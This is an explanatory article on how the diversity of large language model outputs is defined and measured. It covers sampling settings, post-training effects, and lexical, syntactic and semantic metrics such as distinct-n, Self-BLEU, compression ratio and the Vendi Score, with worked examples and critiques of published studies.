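# Measuring the diversity of large language models across domains, languages and training methods

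## What it means for a language model to be diverse

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Researchers use "diverse" to mean several things about these models. Some study whether a model varies its answers when many people ask it the same thing. Others compare its writing with that of rival models, or check how many languages and subjects it can handle. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a score on one is weak evidence about the others.

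Researchers have not agreed on what "diversity" means. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 269 papers from 2019 to mid-2024 with "diverse" or "diversity" in their titles. Of these, 188 measured diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names. Some measures had several names, and the same name sometimes referred to different measures.

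### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

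P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ is the second, and the vertical bar means "given". A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and each reply a user sees is one sample from it.

Suppose the prompt is "Write a metaphor about time" and the model has so far written "Time is a". Suppose also that the next word is "river" with probability 0.6, "thief" with 0.3 and "weaver" with 0.1. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 they stay the same. At T = 0.5 "river" rises to 78%, while "thief" falls to 20% and "weaver" to 2%. At T = 2 the probabilities are 47%, 33% and 19%. Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely words. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only the smallest set of most likely words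 whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, which at T = 1 removes "weaver".

The same model can look more or less diverse depending on its settings. Raising the temperature loosens every word choice, including those where only one word makes sense. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Hivemind* that high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. Some models also no longer let users change the temperature. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both temperature and top-p. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* reports, quoting an error message, that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Outside researchers cannot test how temperature affects the variety of such models' output.

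### Where the probabilities come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, supplies the name George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answers in two sentences and stops.

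The later training that makes an assistant out of a base model goes by the name of post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, token by token. Next often comes preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers and a record of which one people liked better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such pairs to train a separate reward model that gives any answer a score. The language model then writes answers of its own, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In simplified form, the training maximises

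average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward. Each answer is scored separately, so if one metaphor scores slightly above all the others, the model gets the highest average reward by giving that metaphor every time. The KL term is the only part of the formula that counteracts this loss of diversity.

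Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but does not use a reward model. Instead, it trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines a newer method, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, as replacing the reward model with a fixed, rule-based check. This suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check whether the answer is right.

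Measuring how each training stage changes a model's diversity requires a checkpoint from after each stage, and few developers release these. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides them for a family of models, including the base version and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The stages are harder to separate in many current recipes. Some developers now train a set of specialist models and then train one final model to reproduce what the specialists do. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. A model trained this way may not have distinct versions from before and after RLHF.

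### Comparing texts by meaning

A program can count words easily, but to compare meanings it first has to turn text into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the software that produces it aims to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. The usual comparison between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their vector lengths. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, a metaphor about a river might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and one about a stream (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A bread recipe at (0.6, −0.8) has a similarity of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 with the river metaphor.

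Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the similarity between unrelated texts is seldom exactly zero. When Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from a pool covering 100 different prompts, the similarities fell between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format, so their similarity is well above that level even when their ideas differ.

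### One prompt, several kinds of diversity

A model's per-prompt diversity is how much its answers differ when it is given the same prompt many times, such as fifty requests for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues did this with 25 models and found that most answers compared time to a river, while a smaller group compared it to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes this description, although rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers it collected from 15 newer models.

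Across-prompt diversity is the variation among a model's answers to different prompts, such as requests for one metaphor about time, one about love and one about silence. It is the relevant kind of diversity for someone worried about a model's general habits of language, which is why Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) chose it in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*.

Between-model diversity is how much different models' answers to the same prompt differ, for example when each is asked for a metaphor about time. Coverage is the range of languages and tasks a model can handle, such as whether it can write that metaphor in Yoruba as well as in English, and whether it can also draft a contract or explain a diagnosis. Some researchers also use "coverage" to mean how many of the possible good responses to a prompt a model ever gives.

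A model can have one kind of diversity without another, as three invented models show. The first has a fixed image for each of twelve topics, so it always compares time to a river, love to a fire and silence to snow. It has no per-prompt diversity, but a researcher who collects one answer per topic finds twelve different images. The second rotates among a river, a thief and a weaver for every topic. Asked repeatedly about time, it gives three different answers, but it uses only three images across all twelve topics. The third writes fluently in forty languages and compares everything to a river in each of them, so it has wide coverage and hardly any other kind of diversity. Between-model diversity is also separate, because two models can each repeat themselves and still differ from one another, if one always writes about rivers and the other about thieves.

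Variety can also occur within a single answer. In the collection of Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors instead of just one. If a model gives everyone the same list of metaphors, each answer contains variety even though the model is repeating itself.

Counting categories, such as metaphors or languages, doesn't fully describe diversity. Estève and colleagues divide diversity into variety, balance and disparity, a division they take from ecology and other sciences. Variety is the number of categories. Balance is how evenly the items are spread across them. Fifty answers made up of 48 river metaphors, one thief and one weaver have the same variety as fifty split 17, 17 and 16, but far less balance. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other. A test in French, Spanish and Italian has as much variety as one in French, Korean and Yoruba,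 but much less disparity. The survey found pure measures of balance in only three papers, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in models that can give rare answers but hardly ever do.

### Form, content and gibberish

Guo and colleagues, following earlier work by Tevet and Berant, distinguish diversity of form from diversity of content in a language model's answers. Form includes lexical diversity (the range of words) and syntactic diversity (the range of sentence structures), while content is semantic diversity (the range of meanings). For example, "Time is a river that never flows backward" and "Like a stream, the hours run one way only" express the same idea with only the word "a" in common, whereas "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" express different ideas but share three of their four words. Guo and colleagues report that their measures of lexical, syntactic and semantic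 diversity correlate only weakly with each other, so a model's rich vocabulary is poor evidence that it expresses many ideas.

None of these measures accounts for the quality of the text, so nonsense can score higher than good writing. For example, an untrained model with random parameters might pick each word with equal chance from a vocabulary of 50,000. In a text of 100 words, about 99.9% of its words will be distinct. Sensible English scores lower because it repeats words such as "the" and "of". Measures of meaning have the same weakness, because unrelated texts have embeddings that lie far apart. A model that responded to the time prompt with a bread recipe, then a football score, then a rule about tax would score higher than any poet. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that a text must meet a basic standard of quality before its diversity is worth assessing. Similarly, some of the variety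 that a high temperature adds may be noise.

### When variety is a fault

More variety is not always better, even among fluent and relevant answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts the tasks people give to language models into four contexts by aim, and each word of the title stands for one context.

| Context | Aim | How variation counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual ("madness") | Correctness | As error | Naming the capital of France |
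| User-serving ("magic") | Usefulness and novelty | As creativity | Writing a story, brainstorming |
| Societal ("sin") | Fair representation | As a gain; sameness erases or stereotypes people | Describing a person when the prompt gives no details |
| Safety ("heaven") | Robustness | As a weakness | Refusing to give weapons instructions, however a user phrases the request |

The time prompt belongs with the user-serving tasks. Someone who asks for another metaphor wants a new one, so repeating the river metaphor is a failure. The question about France has one right answer, so any different answer is wrong. Methods that add variety to every task can therefore produce errors on questions like this. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) classified tasks by the kind of difference users notice and drew five answers to each question.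 On questions with a single correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for different answers led models to give about two distinct answers on average, at most one of which could be correct.

Even within one context, variation can be acceptable in some respects and not in others. Dhingra points out that two computer programs may look quite different without harm, as long as both give the correct result. In open-ended conversation, a model should treat different users differently, but each user expects it to stay consistent with what it already knows about their preferences.

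Dhingra concludes that output variation depends on the task and its aim, and is not an intrinsic trait of a model. He bases this on existing research, without new experiments, and does not separate two claims. The first is that whether a given amount of variation is good depends on what the user is trying to do, which seems plainly right. The second is that the amount itself depends on the task and is not a trait of the model, which is too strong. The amount does shift with the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors on twelve topics and found that those about time were among the least varied. But at fixed settings a model has a definite distribution of answers to each prompt, and if it repeats itself across thousands of creative prompts, its low variation is very close to a trait.

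Any single diversity score can mislead, because variety is valuable on some prompts and not on others. Suppose two models are each asked five times for a metaphor about time and five times for the capital of France. One gives five different metaphors and says Paris every time. The other repeats one metaphor and names five different capitals. Both average three distinct answers per prompt, though the first model's answers are better on both prompts. Drawing on the philosopher Sarkar's work on biodiversity and culture, Estève and colleagues argue that researchers should choose how to measure diversity based on why they want it. Most of the papers in their survey never state a reason.

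An evaluator could fix the score by rewarding variety on creative prompts and penalising it on factual ones, but this would fail on prompts that call for both sameness and variety. Dhingra gives the example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should agree on the medical facts, avoid dangerous doses, and lay out a range of options, from medicines to therapy. The framework includes this conflict but no rule for resolving it.

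## Measuring variety in words and sentence structure

The easiest way to measure output diversity is to count the words, short phrases, letters and grammatical patterns in a text, ignoring meaning. These surface metrics need no human judges, and most run quickly. However, their scores depend heavily on the amount of text measured, which makes many published comparisons hard to interpret.

For example, three answers to the prompt about time might be "time is a river", "time is a thief" and "time is a river" again.

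### Counting different words

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Linguists count each occurrence of a word as one token, even if a language model would split the word. The three answers have 12 words in total and five different words: time, is, a, river and thief. The ratio is 5/12, or 0.42, and a higher value means more diversity. Psychologists were applying this ratio to speech and writing by the 1940s.

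Distinct-n, which some papers call unique-n, does the same for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Distinct-1 is the type-token ratio. The three answers contain nine two-word sequences, of which four are distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.44. Guo and colleagues' benchmark averages distinct-n for n = 1, 2 and 3. In all of these scores, "river" and "stream" count as no more alike than "river" and "thief".

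Repeating the whole set gives six answers and 24 words, but still only five different words, so distinct-1 falls to 0.21 although the set contains nothing new. The total word count grows in the same way whether each answer gets longer (length bias) or the researcher collects more answers (pool-size bias).

The type-token ratio usually falls as a text gets longer, even when nothing is copied. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) explain in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* that the number of different words grows as a power of the total, with an exponent below 1. If the exponent were 0.7, doubling a text would multiply its different words by 1.62 and cut the type-token ratio by 19%. A model that writes short answers therefore looks more diverse than an equally varied model that writes long ones. Changing a model's settings can also raise its score just by shortening its answers.

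### Repairing the word count

The crudest fix is to cut every text to the same length. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, kept the first 20 words of each news summary, 50 of each scientific abstract and 150 of each story. This misses any repetition after the cutoff, and it removes pool-size bias only if every model also contributes the same number of answers.

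Another repair is to score a fixed number of n-grams. For each n, Guo and colleagues' benchmark draws 40,000 n-grams at random from a model's output and counts the different ones. In the example, 12 words drawn at random from the doubled set include 4.7 different words on average, for a score of 0.39, close to the original 0.42. The metric HD-D computes this kind of average exactly instead of drawing samples. McCarthy and Jarvis proposed it for comparing texts of different lengths, according to the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020).

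The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) slides a window of fixed size along the text and averages the ratio over all positions. With a four-word window, every position in the example contains four different words, so the score is 1.0 both before and after the doubling. Length no longer affects the score, but neither does the repetition of an identical answer. The longer windows used in practice have the same problem, since a model that opens every answer with the same well-written paragraph barely lowers its score. The benchmark therefore counts over the whole pool.

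Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) changes the denominator instead. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, divide the number of different words, N, by the number that random drawing would produce:

EAD = N / ( V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

V is the vocabulary size and C is the total number of words. If every word is equally likely, one draw misses a particular word with probability (V − 1)/V, and all C draws miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that the word appears at least once, and multiplying by V gives the expected number of different words. With a toy vocabulary of ten words, 12 draws should produce 7.2 different words and 24 draws 9.2. EAD for the example is therefore 0.70, and it falls to 0.54 when the text doubles from 12 to 24 words, whereas distinct-1 halves.

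The size of the correction depends on the ratio of the number of words drawn, C, to the vocabulary size, V. In one experiment Liu and colleagues set V to 30,522. At that size, 12 or 24 random draws almost never repeat a word, so EAD gives 0.42 and 0.21, the same scores as the metric it replaces. The correction becomes noticeable in pools of thousands of words, where 10,000 draws should produce about 8,500 different words. In very large pools the denominator levels off at V, and EAD becomes the share of the vocabulary that the model has used. EAD scores are comparable only if they use the same vocabulary size and pools of broadly similar size.

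Liu and colleagues compared EAD with human ratings. Crowd workers rated the variety of replies from ten dialogue systems, 15 replies at a time. On everyday conversations, the correlation with these ratings was 0.67 for distinct and 0.70 for EAD. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the systems, rose more, from 0.42 to 0.62. On film subtitles, both gains were 0.04 or less. These improvements are modest for a test of ten systems, and one system ranked third from the bottom on EAD but third from the top with the human raters. Liu and colleagues also found that EAD still falls with length on text from Twitter, and they advise checking it on a model's training data before using it.

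EAD is still used. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) applies it to two-word runs. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) average it over runs of one to five words. They find that EAD can hold steady or rise while the answers become more similar in meaning.

### Comparing answers with each other

Self-BLEU borrows a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in reference translations made by people. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, had no references for freely generated text, so they used the model's other outputs:

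Self-BLEU = average over all answers s of BLEU(s, all the other answers)

A higher Self-BLEU score means less diversity, and some papers report 1 − Self-BLEU to reverse the direction. For example, a version of Self-BLEU can compare single words and two-word runs. Three of the four words in "time is a thief" and two of its three two-word runs also occur in the other answers. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these two shares, √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71. Each river answer has an identical twin and scores 1, so Self-BLEU, the average of the answers' scores, is 0.90.

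After doubling, the thief answer also has an exact copy, and the score reaches 1.00, the same as for a model that only ever writes one sentence. Each added answer is another place where an n-gram can recur, so the score depends heavily on pool size. But *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out that the *Texygen* paper doesn't make clear how many sentences went into each score.

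Self-BLEU also depends on the length of the n-grams. In *Texygen*, one plain language model scores 0.92 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.41 with n-grams of up to five. For news summaries written by people, the figures in Guo and colleagues' 2023 paper imply a Self-BLEU of 0.27, whereas Shaib and colleagues report 0. Self-BLEU scores from different papers therefore can't be compared.

A pairwise metric compares two answers at a time and averages over all pairs. One simple version uses character 4-grams, meaning every run of four characters, spaces included:

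overlap(a, b) = 4-grams in both answers / different 4-grams in either answer

"Time is a river" and "time is a thief" each contain 12 of these runs. They share seven, all from the opening "time is a", so the overlap is 7/17, or 0.41. The two river answers overlap completely, so the average over the three pairs is 0.61. A higher average again means less diversity.

Doubling the set by copying its answers raises the average overlap to 0.69, because copying adds pairs of identical answers. Collecting new answers from the model doesn't change the expected average, so averaging over pairs removes pool-size bias. For example, if a model writes the river sentence two-thirds of the time and the thief sentence one-third, any two of its answers have an expected overlap of 0.74, whether the researcher collects three or three hundred. Distinct-1 for the same model drops to 0.004 at three hundred answers,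 because the same five distinct words are spread over 1,200 words in total.

Comparing character sequences instead of whole words doesn't remove length bias. Two long English texts have more chances to share sequences such as "ing " and "the ", so their overlap tends to be higher. Character sequences do capture related word forms that whole-word counts miss, since "river" and "rivers" share "rive" and "iver", but they don't capture synonyms.

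Comparing every pair of answers is also slow. A thousand answers make 499,500 pairs, and ten times as many answers make about a hundred times as many pairs. Shaib and colleagues estimated that computing Self-BLEU and similar scores for a dataset of around 50,000 instructions would take between 48 and 800 hours.

### Compressing the text

File compression offers a much faster test for repetition. The program gzip replaces a stretch of characters that it has already met with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. Shaib and colleagues join all of a model's outputs into one file and compute

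compression ratio = original size / compressed size

A higher ratio means less diversity. The paper's prose inverts the fraction, but its formula and scores follow the version used here. Unlike distinct-n, the ratio doesn't require choosing n, because gzip finds repeats of many lengths.

Suppose gzip shrinks a file of 10,000 characters to 4,000, for a compression ratio of 2.5. Appending an exact copy doubles the original size but adds only a few dozen pointers to the compressed file, so the ratio rises to nearly 5. The compression ratio therefore has the same length and pool-size bias as the type-token ratio. In large files, it also depends on the order of the answers, because gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes and misses a sentence that recurs 10,000 words later.

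### Comparing sentence structure

None of the metrics so far detect repeated grammar when the words change. Among 500 summaries by the model FLAN-T5, Shaib and colleagues found 37 that followed one pattern, with phrases such as "Christopher Barry, a 53-year-old man, was" and "Charles Collins, a 28-year-old man, saved". To measure this repetition, researchers can use a program called a tagger to replace each word with its part of speech, then apply the word metrics to the tags. The three example answers all become "noun, auxiliary, determiner, noun". Their nine two-tag sequences include only three distinct ones, so their distinct-2 is 0.33, compared with 0.44 for the words.

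Sequences of tags record only which words stand next to each other. Guo and colleagues (2023) capture the grammatical links between words by using a parser to turn each sentence into a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "time is a river", the standard scheme makes "river" the head and attaches "time", "is" and "a" to it. In "time steals the hours", the head is "steals", with "time" and "hours" attached to it and "the" attached to "hours".

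The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel then scores how similar two trees are. With parts of speech as labels, it works like this:

1. It counts the labels in each tree. The river sentence has two nouns, an auxiliary and a determiner, and the other sentence has two nouns, a verb and a determiner.
2. It gives each word a new label made of its own label and those of the words linked to it. "A" and "the" both become "determiner linked to a noun". No other new labels match.
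3. It repeats the relabelling, so that each label describes a wider part of the tree. Now nothing matches.
4. For every label it multiplies the two trees' counts, and then adds up the products. The nouns contribute 2 × 2, the determiners 1 and the matching label from step 2 another 1, for a total of 6.

Each sentence scores 14 when compared with itself. Dividing 6 by √(14 × 14) gives a similarity of 0.43, and subtracting that from 1 gives a cosine distance of 0.57. Syntactic diversity is the average distance over all pairs of sentences. Guo and colleagues estimate it by averaging the results from five random samples of 2,000 sentences each. The three example answers have a syntactic diversity of zero because "time is a river" and "time is a thief" have the same tree.

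The later benchmark prints a formula for distance that averages WL(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs. But the kernel measures similarity, so the formula taken literally would give higher scores to more repetitive text. The appendix of the 2023 paper gives the missing step, which is to calculate cosine distances from the kernel, as the paper does for embeddings. According to a caption, the paper halves these distances.

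The two papers' scales still do not match. For human stories from the same Reddit collection, the 2023 paper reports 4.8 out of 100 and the benchmark reports 65. Label counts are never negative, so a cosine distance here cannot exceed 1 and a halved one cannot exceed 0.5, which means the benchmark's 65 cannot be a halved distance. Halving would also explain only a factor of two, and the gap is more than thirteenfold. Different node labels might explain it, since the benchmark labels each word with its part of speech, while the earlier paper specifies only that the nodes represent words. Readers can compare scores within either paper but not between them.

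The kernel checks only whether two labels match, so it can count a slight difference in structure as much as a large one. *Wasserstein Graph Distance Based on L1-Approximated Tree Edit Distance Between Weisfeiler-Lehman Subtrees* describes this weakness as particularly severe for traditional metrics of this type. The method also needs a reliable parser, which many languages lack.

### Which scores agree

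To see which metrics are redundant, Shaib and colleagues compared nine of them. They used summaries that six models wrote of 500 articles from each of two English news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. Besides the scores already described, they included an n-gram diversity score that adds up distinct-1 to distinct-4, and a self-repetition score that counts how many other summaries contain each of a summary's four-word sequences. They also tested BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words.

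The table's compression ratio column is derived from the paper's average scores for the six models on CNN/DailyMail. The other two columns are the paper's correlations, and those for length are reported without signs.

| Score | Correlation with compression ratio | Strength of link with length | Correlation between the two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | – | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio of part-of-speech tags | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
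| N-gram diversity | −0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| MATTR | −0.98 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HD-D | −0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Self-repetition | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| BERTScore between summaries | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Self-BLEU | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The negative signs on n-gram diversity, MATTR and HD-D are expected, since those scores rise as diversity increases, while the compression ratio falls. The word-count measures and the compression ratio rank the models almost identically, so reporting several of them adds little. MATTR and HD-D were both designed to resist length bias, but they still track length closely. This could mean that they don't remove the bias, or that the models with the longest summaries actually repeated themselves more.

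With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so self-repetition's 0.70 cannot be distinguished from no relationship. Self-BLEU's near-perfect agreement between datasets mostly reflects a split between two groups of models. Mistral and StableBeluga score between 0.036 and 0.047 on both datasets, while the other four models score 0.002 or less.

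Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting self-repetition, Self-BLEU, and the compression ratios of the text and its part-of-speech tags, and always stating the text length. They reject BERTScore because it barely varies and shows no difference between human and model summaries. The published version, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2025), keeps compression ratios, self-repetition and Self-BLEU. It comes with a Python package, "diversity", that computes the scores and extracts repeated phrases, and a website for browsing them.

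The argument for this set of scores is that they correlate weakly with one another, so they are not redundant. But a score made of pure noise would also correlate weakly with the others, and Shaib and colleagues did not ask people which outputs seemed repetitive. The compression ratio and self-repetition are the best justified, since each measures something a reader could find in the text. The advice on length is sound for any score. On CNN/DailyMail, journalists' full articles have a compression ratio of 2.62 and the human-written summaries 2.28, most likely because the articles are about nine times longer.

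A result can still be clear despite length bias if the bias works against it. FLAN-T5's XSUM summaries average 21 words, the same as the human ones and far fewer than those of the other five models. Their shortness should make them look diverse, yet their compression ratio is 2.67, against 2.28 for the human summaries. Length cannot explain that difference, so FLAN-T5's summaries are more repetitive than the human ones.

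## Measuring variety in meaning

Word counts can't show that two answers express the same idea in different words. Semantic diversity scores are meant to correct this by comparing the answers in a set two at a time and combining the comparisons into one number. Most compare embeddings, while some use a classifier that labels whether one sentence implies another. How the comparisons are combined also matters, because two sets with the same average similarity can contain different numbers of distinct answers.

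### Average distance

The most widely used score turns the cosine similarity of each pair into a distance and averages over all pairs:

mean cosine distance = average over all pairs of 1 − cos(u, v)

A higher mean distance indicates more diversity. Suppose a model responds to the time prompt with a river metaphor at (0.8, 0.6), a stream metaphor at (0.6, 0.8) and, by mistake, a bread recipe at (0.6, −0.8). The river and stream are 0.04 apart, the river and recipe 1.00, and the stream and recipe 1.28, so the mean distance is 0.77, almost all of it due to the recipe.

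Distances can exceed 1 because cosine similarity can be negative. Guo and colleagues halve every distance to keep the score between 0 and 1, so a distance of 0.77 becomes 0.39. Karouzos and colleagues use a scale on which 1 means unrelated, so their 0.3 corresponds to 0.15 in Guo's benchmark.

### Rao's quadratic entropy

In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao described a measure that also takes account of how common each item is:

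Q = sum over all i and j of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of item i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j, and Q is the expected distance between two items drawn at random. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 10%, and any two of these metaphors are 0.3 apart. Two random answers use different metaphors with probability 0.54, so Q is 0.54 × 0.3 = 0.16. If the model used each metaphor a third of the time, Q would rise to 0.20. Q can also rise if the model uses more metaphors or metaphors that are further apart, so it combines the variety, balance and disparity that Estève and colleagues distinguish.

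When researchers give each of n answers an equal share, Q is the mean distance between different answers multiplied by (n − 1)/n, because two random draws can pick the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 metaphors per model and topic and found an average Q of 0.191. Multiplying by 50/49 gives a mean distance of 0.195, or an average similarity of 0.805. They also used Q, as ecologists do, to separate variety within each model from variety between models.

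### Entailment and contradiction

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses an NLI classifier to score how diverse a set of chat replies is. The classifier compares every pair of replies in both directions, since one sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and neutral pairs add nothing.

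If someone asks "Are you coming tonight?", a model might reply "Yes, I'll be there", "I'm definitely coming" and "No, I'm ill". The two acceptances entail each other, which subtracts 1 in each direction. Each acceptance also contradicts the refusal, and the refusal contradicts each acceptance, which adds 4 and brings the score to 2. Scores range from −6 to 6 for three replies and from −90 to 90 for ten, so only sets of the same size are comparable. A second version of the score weights each label by the classifier's confidence, and a third counts neutral pairs as 1.

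This approach suits questions on which people take sides better than it suits metaphors, since calling time a river neither implies nor rules out calling it a thief. If the classifier labels all such pairs neutral, a set of ten different metaphors scores zero. Contradictions can also be mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that one line of models still contradicted itself on questions about values after post-training, and they could not determine whether this reflected a range of views or incoherence.

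You can't always tell from a score's name how it is computed. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes its "NLI Diversity" as an average probability of contradiction but computes the probability of entailment, so lower values mean more diversity.

### The Vendi Score

Ecologists often report diversity as an effective number of species, meaning the number of equally common, wholly different species that would be as diverse as the population observed. They calculate it by taking the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the species' shares:

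effective number = exp(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A model that uses river, thief and weaver metaphors 60%, 30% and 10% of the time has an effective number of metaphors of 2.45, compared with 3 if it used them equally often. This calculation requires someone to sort the answers into categories first, and it ignores how similar the categories are.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, replace the categories with similarities between individual answers. Their score takes four steps:

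1. Compute the similarity of every pair of answers and arrange the results in an n × n matrix K. Each answer has similarity 1 to itself, so the diagonal contains ones.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues of K/n, written λ. Each eigenvalue belongs to one independent direction of variation and gives the share of the set that lies along it. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the species' shares.
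4. Take the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

Vendi Score = exp(−sum of λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all n answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If every pair of answers has similarity 0, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

The Vendi Score is also the effective rank of K, a measure that Roy and Vetterli introduced in signal processing in 2007. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its independent directions, however small. Effective rank gives less weight to small directions by taking the exponential of the entropy of their normalised sizes.

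### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model gives four answers, and every pair has a similarity of 0.8. Each row of K contains one 1 and three 0.8s, which add up to 3.4. Dividing by 4 gives the largest eigenvalue, 0.85, for the direction that all four answers share. The remaining 0.15 is split among three other directions, with 0.05 each. The entropy is 0.138 + 3 × 0.150 = 0.588, and the Vendi Score is exp(0.588) = 1.80.

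Now suppose the four answers form two identical pairs, with a similarity of 0.7 between answers from different pairs. Two of the six similarities are 1 and four are 0.7, so the average is again 0.8. Each row still adds up to 3.4, and the largest eigenvalue is still 0.85. But the remaining 0.15 is now a single eigenvalue, for the direction that separates the two pairs. The entropy falls to 0.138 + 0.285 = 0.423, and the Vendi Score to 1.53.

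| Score | Every pair at 0.8 | Two identical pairs, 0.7 across |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Vendi Score | 1.80 | 1.53 |
| Vendi Score of order 0.5 | 2.54 | 1.71 |
| Vendi Score of infinite order | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Effective rank around the average | 3 | 1 |

The mean distance and Rao's Q show how far apart the answers are on average, but not whether a model has written four slightly different answers or two answers twice each. Friedman and Dieng found this problem in a program that generates molecules, which produced clusters of exact duplicates. Its average dissimilarity was among the highest of the programs compared because the clusters were so unlike one another, but its Vendi Score was the lowest.

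*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting called the order, q, which changes how much small eigenvalues count. The original score has order 1. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they are more sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. But infinite order uses only the largest eigenvalue, and in the example it gives 1.18 both for four different answers and for two answers repeated.

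The last row of the table uses a covariance matrix, which describes how answers vary around their average. This removes the direction they all share and rescales the remaining variation to add up to 1, so the measure ignores how large the differences are. Four answers with a similarity of 0.99 between every pair would still have an effective rank of 3, although their Vendi Score would be 1.05. Schaeffer and colleagues compute effective rank from covariance. Time is their least diverse metaphor topic by Rao's Q within each model but the second most diverse of the 12 by effective rank, because the small differences among its many river metaphors point in many directions.

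Neither kind of count gives the number of ideas. If an embedding model gives different metaphors a similarity of about 0.7 and rewordings of one metaphor about 0.8, the first set in the example could be four versions of the river metaphor, and the second could be two versions of the river metaphor and two of the thief metaphor. The Vendi Score would then be higher for the first set, which has only one idea.

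### Reading a Vendi Score

Adding an exact copy of every answer leaves the Vendi Score unchanged, which makes it more robust than the word-based ratios. But collecting new answers changes the score. For example, if every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8, a set of four scores 1.80 and a set of fifty scores 3.52. Researchers should therefore only compare scores from sets of the same size.

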